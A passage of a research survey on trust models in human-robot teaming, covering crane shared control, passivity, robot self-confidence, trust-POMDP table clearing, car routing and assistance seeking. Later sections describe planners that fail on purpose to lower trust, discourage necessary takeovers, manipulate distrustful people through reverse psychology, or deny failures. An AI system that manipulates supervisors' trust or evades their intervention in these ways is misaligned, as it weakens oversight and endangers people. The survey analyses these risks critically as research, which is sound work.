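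From 2020 to 2024, Wang led a project with the US Army on bounding overwatch, a tactic in which some vehicles advance while others protect them. The Automotive Research Center's *Trust-based Symbolic Motion and Task Planning for Multi-robot Bounding Overwatch* describes a human operator who supervises the vehicles and intervenes if necessary. The software must decide where each vehicle should stop and whether that vehicle can be trusted to protect the others.

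Zheng, Smereka and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Optimization based Trustworthiness Model for Multi-robot Bounding Overwatch*, proposed a score for how well each robot can protect its teammates. The planner turns the scores into a cost map and searches for the most trustworthy path. They demonstrated the method in a robot simulator. Trustworthiness here is a property of the robot and its position. It is closer to expected performance than to a supervisor's attitude, so it is a more natural basis for choosing paths.

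The project planned experiments with ground robots in Wang's laboratory, and its publications include a 2023 article on trust in off-road teams. In separate work at Clemson, Zanone and Mohammadpour Velni built simulation tools to gather data from people supervising a swarm of robots that spreads out to cover an area (*Trust-based Performance Optimization for Human-Swarm Collaboration*). They first trained a trust model on a single robot, then extended it to the swarm.

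Such data can show whether a model predicts trust accurately, but not whether a rise in trust is a good time to ask for a route, because a supervisor's trust can rise when there is no shortcut to take.

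## Systems that rate the operator or themselves

Wang and colleagues' planner acts on an estimate of what the supervisor thinks of each robot. Some other systems act on a rating of how well the operator is controlling the robot, or on a score for the robot's own competence. Papers often call the operator rating "robot-to-human trust", and Clemson University's *Computational Human-Robot Trust Models* describes such models as "artificial". A low operator rating usually reduces the person's control, while a low score for the robot's competence increases it.

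### A crane that restrains unsteady operators

In *Trust Adaptation Leads to Lower Control Effort in Shared Control*, Broad, Schultz and colleagues (2016) built a system that rates the operator of a simulated crane. The crane is a winch on an overhead rail with a load hanging from it on a string, and careless winch movements make the load swing like a pendulum. The operator traces a path for the load with a joystick, and about a second later an automatic controller moves the winch and the string so that the load follows it. These roles stay fixed, so control never switches, but the rating determines how much of the operator's steering reaches the controller.

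After each run, the software compares the path she requested with the path the load took. It uses the Fréchet distance, which is often explained with a person walking a dog. Each follows a separate curve without turning back, and the distance is the shortest lead that would let both reach the end. A large distance means that she asked for movements the load could not follow. The rating then changes as follows:

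new rating = old rating + γ × P(deviation)

Here γ (gamma) sets the speed of learning, and P is the probability of that deviation under a bell curve fitted to the operator's earlier runs. The rating stays between 0.1 and 1.

The printed formula doesn't do what Broad and colleagues describe, which is to lower the rating after large deviations and give those deviations the most weight. A probability is never negative, so with a fixed γ the rating could move in only one direction. A bell curve also gives an ordinary deviation a higher probability than an extreme one, so ordinary runs would change the rating most. Some ratings rose and others fell in the experiment, so the software presumably set the sign in a way that the formula omits.

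The software multiplies the speed of the operator's input by the rating and filters out quick movements. The filter's cutoff, in cycles per second, is 2.9 × rating³ + 0.1. The last column below, calculated from the filter type, gives the share of a once-a-second back-and-forth movement that gets through.

| Operator rating | Speed | Filter cutoff (cycles per second) | Once-a-second movement |
|---|---|---|---|
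| 0.3 | 30% | 0.18 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.46 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 1.58 | 99% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 3.00 | 100% |

Broad and colleagues reason that skilled operators make quick movements on purpose, while a novice's quick movements are mostly overshoots and corrections.

The experiment had 22 participants, two of whom were excluded because they had misunderstood the task. Everyone first did three easy runs, with the rating set to 0.1, 0.5 and 1 in varying order, and the software used the results to calculate a starting value for each person. Participants then attempted 15 mazes of increasing difficulty, modelled on the zigzag corridor in a certification test for crane operators. The rating stayed at its starting value for one group and changed after every run for the other.

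The outcome measure was control effort, the average size of the accelerations that the controller commanded. On the five hardest mazes, control effort was significantly lower for the group with changing ratings (p < 0.01). The groups did not differ significantly on the easy and medium mazes.

This is a fairer comparison than most in this literature, because both groups had the same controller and a personal rating, and only the updating differed. Its weakness is that it measures performance by effort. A load that hardly moves needs hardly any effort, so moving cautiously improves the score. Broad and colleagues acknowledge that the filter and the reduced speed can lengthen the task, but they did not compare completion times or collisions. They chose effort as their only performance measure because it would apply to other tasks too.

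Slower steering can't explain the whole result, though. Seven of the ten people with changing ratings finished with a higher rating than they started with, and the effort needed to follow them still fell. Practice may account for part of that drop, since effort also fell in the group whose ratings never changed.

### Trust in both directions

*A Mixed-Initiative Haptic Teleoperation Strategy for Mobile Robotic Systems* (Saeidi, Wagner and Wang, 2017) describes a system that combines a rating of the operator with a computed value for the operator's trust in the robot. The operator drives a mobile robot remotely with a haptic control device, which can push back against her hand. The trust value determines how the software mixes her commands with the autonomous controller's, and the rating scales the force she feels.

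In the 2017 slides *Trust-Based Control and Motion Planning for Multi-Robot Systems*, Wang classifies the trust model as a time-series model, like Lee and Moray's plant equation. To correct overtrust and undertrust, Wang computes trust from objective measures. The result is closer to a recommendation, based on how much an unbiased person would trust the robot, than to an estimate of how much this operator trusts it.

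In the simplest version of such a scheme, the autonomous controller's share would equal the trust value. If the operator commands 0.2 metres per second and the controller commands 0.8, the robot would drive at 0.62 metres per second with trust at 0.7, and at 0.44 with trust at 0.4. Saeidi and colleagues may use a different function.

Unlike the crane's rating, theirs does not change the operator's share of the command. If the force pushes her hand to the left and she has a reason to go right, she can push against it, which takes effort, and her input still counts.

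In an experiment with 30 people, automatic allocation raised task performance by 12.8% and reduced workload by 10.7% compared with letting operators set the level of autonomy themselves. This is some of the best evidence that automatic allocation can beat a person's own choices, because the same person was available to help in both conditions. It is weaker evidence for basing the allocation on trust, because setting the level by hand is itself work, and almost any reasonable automatic rule might have reduced workload.

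Saeidi and colleagues also compared their method with an "optimal" allocation. Operators were more satisfied with the trust-based method and trusted it 10.1% more. The reported improvements in performance and workload are only over manual allocation, so they do not show that computing trust produces better driving than optimizing the allocation directly.

*Reconciling Conflicting Intents* also uses trust in both directions for remotely driven mobile robots, and aims to resolve conflicts between the operator's and the robot's intentions. It combines several trust factors with a Kalman filter, which updates an estimate by weighing each new measurement against a prediction.

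### Adding self-confidence

An earlier Clemson design, described in *Trust and self-confidence based autonomy allocation for robotic systems* (Saeidi and Wang, 2015), did switch between manual and autonomous control. It computed both trust and self-confidence from objective measures, because people's choices in the plant experiments had depended on the difference between the two. Saeidi and Wang's experiments indicated that the scheme could reproduce how people allocate control.

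Because copying people's choices also copies their mistakes, Saeidi and Wang added an algorithm that gradually moves the operator towards a better pattern of choices. It uses nonlinear model predictive control, which repeatedly simulates the near future under different choices, takes the first step of the best option and plans again. A gradual change may be easier to accept than a sudden one, but they demonstrated the correction only in simulation, where the simulated person responds as the model predicts.

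*Incorporating Trust and Self-Confidence Analysis in the Guidance and Control* of semi-autonomous mobile robots (Saeidi and Wang, 2019) extended this line of work from choosing the mode to guiding the robot. Computing self-confidence is attractive because people's reports of it can be badly wrong. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), seven novices rated their confidence in intervening at 7.0 on average, compared with 6.8 for five experts and 4.17 for seven people of intermediate skill. Yet the novices' interventions were worse than those of experienced participants, and in some scenarios worse than leaving the robot alone. A rule that subtracted reported self-confidence from trust would have given these novices control too readily.

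Once the software computes self-confidence from performance, however, it is no longer measuring a belief. It has become another operator rating.

### Why changing control can make a machine unstable

An operator using a haptic device can feel a switch in control, unlike one who sets waypoints on a screen, because the operator's hand, the device and the robot form a loop. A sudden change in one part can push the others. Wang's 2017 slides mark the functions of both trust values as "possible sources of instability".

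A joystick can act like a spring, pulling the operator's hand back towards the centre. At a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, pushing it 10 centimetres to one side stores 0.5 joules. If a new operator rating doubles the stiffness at that moment, the stored energy rises to 1 joule, although the operator has done no extra work. The joystick then returns to the centre with that energy. If the stiffness halves again there, the joystick swings 14 centimetres to the other side, where another doubling would raise the energy to 2 joules.

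Either stiffness would be harmless if it stayed fixed, but switching between them at the wrong moments makes each swing larger than the last, until friction, the operator's grip or a mechanical stop limits it. Communication delay makes this worse, because a force meant to oppose the hand's movement can arrive after the hand has changed direction and push it in its new direction.

The usual answer is to make the system passive, which means it can never give out more energy than it has received plus any it stored at the start. The motors still use power, but the control system must not feed surplus energy into the movement. Wang (2018) explains in *Trust-Based Control, Decision-Making, and Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration Systems* that passive systems are stable and that connecting passive parts produces a larger passive system. Engineers can therefore check the haptic device,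 the communication link and the robot separately.

On the robot's side, the Clemson design uses a passivity observer and a passivity controller. The observer tracks energy flowing in and out by calculating power as force multiplied by speed and adding it up over time. When more energy has gone out than come in, the controller adds resistance to absorb the difference. For example, if the excess is 0.4 joules and the robot is moving at 0.2 metres per second, a resisting force of 2 newtons for one second would absorb it.

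Scaling a force signal without adjusting the speed to match can also add energy. A force of 5 newtons at 0.2 metres per second carries 1 watt. If the software doubles the force but leaves the speed unchanged, the output is 2 watts, and the extra watt has to come from somewhere. Halving the speed signal as well would keep the power constant. Balachandran, De Stefano and colleagues (2022), in *Passive arbitration in adaptive shared control of robots*, warn that scaling forces without matching the speeds makes the whole system lose passivity. They also note that an existing method for keeping scaled forces passive suffers from position drift.

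Passivity can also make the controls sluggish by adding resistance. Saeidi and colleagues give guidelines for adjusting how faithfully the system transmits force and speed while keeping it passive. Passivity complements a safety monitor but can't replace one, because the guarantee covers only energy and a passive robot can still roll into a wall.

The group later applied the argument to a team of robots in which the operator steers a single leader. The software selects the robot with the highest trust value as leader, and the operator feels a force based on that robot's position relative to its neighbours. Each change of leader abruptly connects the operator's device to a different robot, so Wang's 2018 slides use a version of passivity for switched systems. This handles the mechanical jolt, but frequent changes could still confuse the operator.

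### Robots that score their own competence

A robot can also rate itself and ask for help when the score is low. Roehr and Shi proposed such a rule in their 2010 paper *Using a self-confidence measure for a system-initiated switch between autonomy modes*, which came from DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence. They had in mind a rover and a smaller scout exploring the Moon, with operators on Earth.

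The robot stays autonomous as long as:

robot self-confidence > 1 − trust

Trust here is the robot's success rate at the task and does not measure the operator's attitude. Until the robot has completed a required number of runs, the software mixes that rate with a starting guess. For example, if the guess is 0.5, the required number of runs is 100 and the robot has succeeded on 90% of its first 40 runs, trust is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66. At that level of trust, the robot asks for help if its self-confidence falls to 0.34.

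Trust stays fixed during a task, while self-confidence changes from moment to moment. Roehr and Shi define self-confidence as the estimated probability of completing the task, given past experience, the robot's state and progress so far. A navigating robot should lower its self-confidence when it can't find or follow a path to the next waypoint. They leave most of the calculation for future work.

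This rule gives a robot with a good record more freedom, perhaps too much. With trust at 0.9, the robot would carry on alone even with an estimated 15% chance of success. With trust at 1, it would ask for help only if its self-confidence was zero. A better rule would compare the robot's current chance of success with its chance if a person helped, and take into account the time that person would spend.

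Roehr and Shi tested the idea with a simulated robot and a simulated operator. Random events lowered the robot's self-confidence, and the operator took about a minute to respond and failed to help 10% of the time. After one such failure, the robot went back to manual mode because its score had not recovered. The simulation raised the robot's level of autonomy only after 100 runs with at least 80% success. The simulation illustrates how the rule works, but Roehr and Shi built the benefits of good help into it and left tests on real robots for future work.

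*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) tested how people respond to a report of a robot's self-confidence. In an online study, participants guided a robot through a grid and could switch freely between driving it themselves and letting it drive. Before the task, some received the report.

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2024) centres on Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, a method that rates the robot against the user's expectations. A robot that normally needs nine minutes for a route should score well if the user allows twelve minutes and badly if the user allows six.

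Participants took more control when the robot reported low self-confidence and less when it reported high self-confidence. They also had fewer task failures, and their stated trust rose slightly. No software forced a change of mode, so the benefit came from people using the reports to make their own decisions. Conlon and colleagues caution that a report made before a longer or more complex task quickly becomes outdated, and people may then push the robot beyond its abilities.

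Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir's next design updates the score during the task. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (2024) addresses changes such as damage to the robot, a new assignment or unexpected surroundings. A robot that reassesses itself after such an event could tell the operator that its earlier score is no longer valid, without interrupting her every few seconds.

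Recent work extends self-assessment to robots run by large neural networks. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) studies blended control of a robot that picks up and stacks objects. One network infers what the person is trying to do, and another turns images and instructions into movements. Confidence in each affects the robot's share of control. The paper checks whether, for example, intentions inferred with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. It tests the movement network's confidence on recorded observations, including unfamiliar scenes. Such tests can reveal overconfidence, but they don't measure whether a live operator would finish sooner or with fewer errors.

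In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) tested mixed-initiative switching in simulation and then with a real robot in a realistic disaster setting. They concluded that operators who can switch modes navigate better than operators limited to a single mode, such as pure teleoperation. This supports having both modes available, whether the operator or the robot chooses between them.

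### When the person sees what the robot cannot

A low operator rating can take control away from a person who has noticed something the robot has not detected. If someone steps under the crane's load and an operator rated 0.3 steers sharply away, the filter would remove nearly all of a quick movement, and the load would move at less than a third of the speed she asked for. If her swerve did get through and the load failed to follow it closely, her rating for the next run could fall. The software would then penalize her for the awareness that Broad and colleagues give as the reason for including a person.

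The crane's rating depends only on how closely the load followed the operator's path, so it can't be used to distinguish a deviation made for a good reason from clumsy control. A smooth path to the wrong corner of the maze would earn a high rating. *The ATTUNE model for Artificial Trust Towards Human Operators* (2024) combines the operator's attention, where she seems to be heading, her actions and her performance. Knowing her destination could help the software recognize a deliberate detour. The researchers tested the rating on recordings from an earlier disaster-response experiment, so it did not change control while anyone was driving.

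A robot's low score for itself does not raise this objection, because it brings the person in. The danger with self-rating is a robot that is wrong and confident. *Robot Trust and Self-Confidence Role Arbitration Method for Physical Human-Robot Collaboration* (Qiao Wang, 2024) uses the robot's scores for both the person and itself to settle their roles when they work in physical contact, where the person can also feel the robot's resistance.

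One reply is to let the person overrule the robot. In her final report to the US Air Force, Wang assumes that human interventions always take precedence over a robot's autonomous controller, as long as they don't endanger the system. When the safety monitor detects a violation, it returns control to the robot's own planner, and the supervisor can't override the monitor. If the robot's sensors register tall grass as a wall, a supervisor who can see that it is grass still can't send the robot through.

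Removing the monitor would be a poor solution because it would give overconfident novices the same power as well-informed experts. A better arrangement might let the supervisor mark the obstacle as false and continue slowly enough that the robot could stop on contact. That would protect the robot without the software having to judge her skill.

Experiments on this problem have to create disagreements on purpose. In a driving-simulator study, Izadi compared three ways of sharing the steering and told 27 people to avoid 40% of the obstacles on the same side as the automation and 60% on the opposite side. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* offers a related measure, how much authority the robot keeps while its commands conflict with the person's. A low value is good when the person is right and bad when the person is wrong, so an experiment would need to include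 both cases and score them separately. The crane mazes included neither case, because the load's controller had no destination of its own that could conflict with the person's.

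## Planning with a forecast of trust: table clearing and car routes

A robot can also leave mode switching entirely to the person and choose its actions with her likely response in mind. Its planner forecasts how each action will change her trust, and how that change will affect the chance that she takes over later.

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues develop this idea in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, using a robot arm that clears a table holding three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The planner decides only the order in which the robot reaches for the objects, one at a time. Each time, the person either lets the robot continue or stops it and moves the object herself.

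### A planning problem with a hidden part

The researchers describe the task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard mathematical model for choosing a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden. It has five ingredients:

- The state consists of the objects still on the table and the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7. The robot can see the objects but not the trust.
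- The actions are reaching for each of the remaining objects.
- The observations are whether the person takes over and, if she doesn't, whether the robot succeeds.
- The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, such as the chance that trust rises from 4 to 5 after the robot moves a bottle.
- The reward is a score for each outcome.

"Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. A person's response depends on everything she has seen the robot do, but Chen and colleagues compress that history into the single trust number and call the result a trust-POMDP.

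Because trust is hidden, the planner works with a belief about it, which the software updates after every action. The solution to a POMDP is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every possible belief. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over the task, so an action can be worthwhile because it reveals something about trust or changes it.

| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
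| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person takes over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A takeover scores less than a success because it requires effort from the person. Dropping a bottle carries no penalty because the bottles are sealed and the person can pick them up.

### Why the bottle goes first

As an invented example, suppose there is only one bottle and one glass, and the robot never fails. The person takes over the bottle 10% of the time regardless of her trust. She takes over the glass 60% of the time if her trust is low and 20% if it is high. Her trust starts low and becomes high once she has seen the robot succeed.

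- Glass first: 0.4 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.1
- Bottle first: 0.9 × 1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 3) + 0.1 × (0.4 × 3) = 3.18

The bottle itself earns 0.9 in either order, so the whole gain comes from its effect on the glass. If her trust were already high, both orders would earn 3.3.

A planner that ignores trust treats the 60% as fixed, so it calculates an expected reward of 2.1 for either order. Chen and colleagues used a planner of this kind as their baseline, and it moved the glass first, then the can, then the bottles. Each later reward counted 1% less than the one before, which probably explains this order, since even a small discount puts the largest reward first when the orders are otherwise equal.

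### Learning how people respond

To fit the model, the researchers recruited 231 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept data from 222. Participants watched videos of the robot reaching for each object, chose whether to take over, and then answered four questions about their trust. The robot always succeeded in one round of data collection and often failed in the other.

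The trust model is a linear equation with random variation:

new trust = α × old trust + β

The values of α and β depend on the object and on what happened to it. Successes raised trust and failures lowered it, while takeovers did not change it or lowered it slightly. People with higher trust lost more of it after a failure.

The takeover model has two steps, where S is the same logistic function as in OPTIMo:

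- confidence that the robot will succeed = S(γ × trust + η)
- chance of leaving the robot alone = S(confidence × reward for success + (1 − confidence) × reward for failure)

The researchers fitted γ and η separately for each object. For the glass, a confidence of 75% gives 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 9 = 0, so the person leaves the robot alone half the time. At 90% confidence, she leaves it alone 86% of the time.

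The second step works poorly for safe objects. For a bottle, the sum can only range from 0 to 1, so the predicted chance of a takeover lies between 27% and 50%. The prediction for someone with complete confidence in the robot is that they would take over 27% of bottles but only 5% of glasses, although the participants took over glasses more often. A fitted multiplier on the rewards would solve this.

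Including trust improved the fit only slightly. The log-likelihood, where higher means a better fit, rose from −156.40 to −153.37. The version with trust has at least three more fitted parameters, and AIC, a common criterion for comparing models, effectively subtracts one from the log-likelihood for each, which would cancel the gain.

### Two tests with a robot that never failed

Chen and colleagues then compared the trust-POMDP with the baseline in two experiments, one online with 201 people watching videos and one in a laboratory with 20 people and a real robot arm. Each person worked with only one planner. The robot estimated trust from its model, not from the participants' ratings.

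| | Online | In person |
|---|---|---|
| Participants (trust-POMDP, baseline) | 101, 100 | 10, 10 |
| Reduction in takeovers of the can | 54% | 100% |
| Reduction in takeovers of the glass | 31% | 71% |
| Difference in total reward, in standard deviations | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| p-value for total reward | 0.006 | 0.004 |

The researchers suggest that the online effect was smaller because participants saw only videos and some paid little attention. Trust rose about equally under both planners. The trust-POMDP did better because it left the risky objects until trust had risen.

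This is good evidence that the order matters, but weaker evidence for the trust model. A fixed rule of moving the safest object first would have produced the same bottles-to-glass order without estimating trust, and nobody tested it. The trust-POMDP could do better by going straight to the glass when trust is already high, but it would gain almost nothing by doing so on a table with five objects.

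The in-person data also showed that early successes raised trust more than later ones. When the researchers refitted the model to include this, the planner moved the can second instead of fourth, because an earlier success would raise trust more.

### A robot that fails on purpose

Chen and colleagues warn that maximizing trust can make the team perform worse. To show this, they changed the model so that the robot would break the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try is then worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 on average, so the person should take over.

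The best plan was then to reach for the glass first, while trust was still low and she was likely to step in. Next, the researchers gave the planner the option of failing deliberately and cut the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3. The new plan started with the can to test the person's trust. If she took over, her trust was probably low already, and the robot soon went for the glass. If she let it continue, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles to lower her trust and left the glass until last.

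With these rewards, the robot loses 0.3 points by deliberately failing with a bottle, so failing is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a takeover at the glass by at least about 4 percentage points. With the original reward of 1, it would have to raise that chance by about 13 percentage points.

The researchers tested deliberate failure only in simulation. Over 10,000 runs, it averaged −1.33, compared with −1.67 for a trust-maximizing policy, a difference of only 0.1 standard deviations. The trust-maximizing policy also began with the glass, because a takeover would prevent a failure that damaged trust. Deliberate failure may therefore also have only a small advantage over an honest plan that starts with the glass.

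The robot arm in these experiments couldn't speak, and Chen and colleagues argue that people may ignore a warning from a machine that has worked well for a long time. But using a light or a sound to ask the person to take the glass would be simpler to try than dropping bottles, and other robots do ask for help directly.

### Routes that put the easy stretches first

*Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2022) applies the same kind of model to a car that chooses its own route. The driver can take over at any time. The car may meet a pedestrian crossing the road, an obstacle in its lane or an oncoming truck in the next lane, and its software has advance information about which of these is on each stretch of the route.

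The researchers showed 100 online participants videos of nine incidents each. Participants said whether they would take over and then rated their trust. Ethics rules kept crashes out of the videos, so the data don't show how a crash affects trust. Including trust improved the prediction of takeovers far more than in the table-clearing task, raising the log-likelihood from −446.83 to −359.37.

The car earns 3 points for handling a pedestrian, 2 for an obstacle, 1 for a truck and 5 for an empty stretch. Manual driving earns nothing, because Sheng and colleagues want drivers to be free to read or use their phones. The planner that used trust and the baseline that ignored it chose these routes:

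| Stretch | Trust-based route | Baseline route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Truck | Pedestrian |
| 2 | Empty | Empty |
| 3 | Obstacle | Obstacle |
| 4 | Pedestrian | Truck |

Both routes contain the same incidents and earn 11 points if the driver never takes over. The baseline assumes a fixed chance of a takeover for each type of incident, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, so it should rate the two routes equally. Starting with the pedestrian looks like an arbitrary tie-break. As in the table-clearing task, a rule that put the easiest incident first would have produced the trust-based order.

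The researchers tested the routes on 22 people in a driving simulator, 11 on each route. The simulated car sounded an alarm before every incident and always handled it safely. In their abstract, Sheng and colleagues say that people on the trust-based route gave more positive answers in a survey after the drive. These participants were generally more confident that the car would get them there safely and thought the route suited them better, but the researchers report no significance tests for these answers.

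Drivers on the trust-based route also took over less often and earned significantly more points (p < 0.01). These are one result, because only takeovers could reduce the score. The experiment did not compare safety, since the car never failed, and the paper does not report travel times.

Two results show the limits of the forecast. Average trust on the trust-based route fell at the obstacle and again at the pedestrian, although the car handled both. None of the 22 drivers took over for the truck, but the takeover formula, also used for table clearing, gives each driver at least a 27% chance of taking over, or about six takeovers in total.

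### Trust, distance and energy

A route that protects trust may be longer, so Sheng and colleagues computed sets of Pareto optimal plans, which are plans that can't be improved on one goal without getting worse on another.

When only distance counted, the best route ran through points A, C, E, I and K on the map. When only trust on arrival counted, the best route was longer and ran through A, D, F, H and K. Giving both goals a weight of 0.5 produced a compromise route through A, B, E, I and K.

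Even with equal weights, how much each goal matters depends on the units. The map measures distance in units of 10 miles. Suppose one route is 10 units long and ends with trust at 4, while another is 11 units long and ends with trust at 5.5. With equal weights, their scores are −3 and −2.75, so the longer route scores higher. If distances were in miles, the scores would be −48 and −52.25, and the shorter route would score higher.

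Energy use depends on the other two goals, because the researchers assume that manual driving uses 1.25 times as much energy per mile as automated driving. A 100-mile trip with half the distance driven by hand would use as much energy as 112.5 automated miles. A longer, 110-mile route with no takeovers would use slightly less. This advantage depends on the 1.25 figure, which the researchers did not measure.

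### Making trust part of the instructions

In the car study, trust on arrival is one goal among several. Yu, Dong and colleagues (2024) instead make trust requirements part of the task in *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*. Their car must visit three intersections in order, never let trust fall below 2 out of 7, and arrive with at least a 50% probability that trust is 6 or more.

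They express the instructions in an extension of the temporal logic that Wang and colleagues used for their robots. The extension allows conditions on beliefs, such as the 50% in the last requirement, as well as on places. The software turns the instructions into an automaton, which records progress like a checklist, and combines it with the POMDP. It then searches for the policy most likely to complete the checklist. This is harder than ordinary planning because a belief can take infinitely many values, so the software computes upper and lower bounds on the probability of success.

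The printed formula does not enforce the minimum level of trust. It has the form "no low trust until the car eventually completes its visits and arrives with high trust". In this logic, "A until B" requires A only before B becomes true. On any trip that will end successfully, "the car will eventually succeed" is already true at the start, so the formula allows low trust along the way. Repeating the condition for each leg of the trip would fix this.

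Yu and colleagues tested two sets of instructions on 21 people in a driving simulator. According to the 2023 preprint, the software predicted an 84% success rate for the first set, and 18 drivers met the requirements. For the second, it predicted 73%, and 17 drivers met them. Across both sets, the trust-aware routes succeeded 85% of the time and the shortest routes 77.5%. Those percentages would fit 34 and 31 successes in 40 trips, a difference of only three. Average trust was 4.60 on the trust-aware routes and 4.39 on the shortest ones. The paper gives no significance test for either comparison.

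Drivers did not necessarily trust the car more after watching it handle the same incident several times. Some said they would have trusted it more if it had braked earlier for pedestrians, which suggests changing how the car drives could achieve more than changing its route.

### Winning trust without deserving it

If a planner gets more reward when people don't take over, it may learn to discourage takeovers that would prevent accidents. Whether it does depends on the reward function and on what the planner assumes about the robot's abilities.

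In the table-clearing task, the penalty for failure gives an unreliable robot less reason to discourage takeovers. The robot earns 3 points for moving the glass, −9 for breaking it, and 0 if the person takes over, so it gains by winning enough trust to prevent a takeover only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time. A robot that succeeds 80% of the time would still gain by discouraging takeovers, although it would break one glass in five. If a takeover earned 1 point, the threshold would rise to about 83%.

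Sheng and colleagues use the same scores, 3 and −9, for pedestrians. With these scores, the automated mode rates higher than a takeover as long as the car hits fewer than one pedestrian in four. Even this weak penalty has no effect on the choice of route, because the planner assumes that the car never fails. The trust-based route also takes drivers past a truck and along an empty road first, which builds their trust and makes them less likely to intervene when they reach the pedestrian. This is harmless if the car never fails, but on real roads, where drivers may also respond late, it could leave them least ready for the most dangerous incident.

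Yu and colleagues' instructions require trust to be high on arrival, but none of the conditions concern whether the car deserves that trust. A planner could meet them by avoiding every stretch of road that would reveal a weakness in the car.

Rewarding a robot for correct advice protects better against manipulation than rewarding it for being trusted. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang simulated a robot that scouts 15 sites and advises a person whether to wear heavy protective gear. In one version, people with low trust do the opposite of what the robot advises. If the reward covers only injuries and lost time, the robot can gain reward by giving bad advice, because the person does the reverse and her trust stays low, so she keeps doing so. In another version, people with low trust ignore the robot and decide for themselves, and the manipulation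 disappears.

Guo, Shi and Yang's remedy was a bonus for gaining trust, which the robot receives only when its advice matches what is at the site. The bonus is worth about 30 points at the first site and almost nothing at the last, where the robot would still manipulate a distrustful person. With an accurate robot and people who started with low trust and did the opposite of its advice, the bonus lowered the average mission score from −768 to −833 and raised final trust from 0.22 to 0.35.

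The actions available to the planner matter too. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) reports an experiment on ways for a robot to repair trust. A long explanation worked best when trust was low, but denial was best at preventing a loss of trust after a failure. The researchers plan to use their model to compute a policy for managing trust. If the reward were trust alone and denial were one of the options, such a policy could well have the robot deny its failures. Removing denial from the options would be safer than relying on the reward to discourage it.

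*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that treats influence and trust as competing goals. It controls an automated car that repeatedly merges in front of the same human driver, who is another road user rather than a supervisor. People learn to block a car that is always polite and predictable, so one version of the planner keeps the driver unsure whether the car will give way. Another version behaves predictably, and a third alternates between the two depending on how recent merges have gone.

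Thirty people each drove 20 merges against every version in a simulator. Median trust was 5 out of 7 for the predictable version, 3 for the alternating one and 2 for the unpredictable one. The alternating version was about as good as the unpredictable one at getting people to yield. The "trust" term in the planner's cost function mostly rewards the car for being predictable and gives much less weight to the driver's belief that the car will give way, so it does not measure trust directly. The planner also rejects any manoeuvre whose estimated task cost, which includes the risk of collision, exceeds a fixed limit, so more influence over the driver cannot make up for too much danger. In the car-routing reward, by contrast, three pedestrians handled safely cancel out one that the car hits.

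In the human experiments by Chen and by Sheng, the robot or car never failed, so every takeover was unnecessary and fewer takeovers always counted as an improvement. A stricter test would include some failures and count takeovers that prevented a failure separately from unnecessary ones, because a planner that has only learned to win trust would reduce both.

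## Asking for help before the supervisor interrupts: object collection and delivery

In the tests of table clearing and car routing, the machine never failed and never asked for help. Dong Hae Mangalindan, Vaibhav Srivastava and colleagues ran experiments with a simulated robot that collects objects from grocery shelves. This robot can fail, and it can ask the supervisor to do the job before she decides to interrupt.

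### The task and its score

For each object, the robot either tries to collect it alone or asks for help. If it asks, the supervisor collects the object by steering the robot's arm with a joystick. If it tries alone, she can let it work or interrupt and collect the object herself. An object is hard if an obstacle blocks the arm's direct path to it, and easy otherwise.

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
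| Robot collects the object | 3 |
| Robot asks for help | 1 |
| Supervisor interrupts | 0 |
| Robot fails | −4 |

The supervisor does the same joystick work whether the robot asks for help or the supervisor interrupts, so the extra point for a request reflects the researchers' wish to discourage interruptions.

The robot succeeds on 75% of hard objects when the supervisor leaves it alone, so an uninterrupted attempt is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. Asking for help is worth 1 point. The trust model estimates the chance that she will leave the robot alone. If only the current object is considered, the robot should try a hard one when that chance is above 1 ÷ 1.25 = 80%.

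### Two levels of trust

In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) first studied supervisors who had no other task. They recruited 39 students and kept the data from 33, excluding people who ignored instructions or kept checking their phones. Each person supervised the robot through 41 easy and 30 hard objects. The robot asked for help at random, on 10% of easy objects and 33% of hard ones, so the researchers could see how requests affected people.

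They then fitted a model with a hidden trust state that is either high or low. On easy objects, people almost always left the robot alone. On hard ones, they did so 94% of the time if their trust was high and 43% if it was low. The model also gives the probability that trust changes after each event:

| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Success on an easy object | 100% | 0% |
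| Failure or interruption on an easy object | 29% | 0% |
| Request on an easy object | 100% | 0% |
| Success on a hard object | 100% | 64% |
| Failure or interruption on a hard object | 67% | 12% |
| Request on a hard object | 100% | 13% |

Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that asking for help with a hard object can repair trust, perhaps because the robot seems cautious. But their 13% estimate has a standard error of 17 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero. The evidence that asking for help does not damage high trust is stronger, with a standard error of 6 points.

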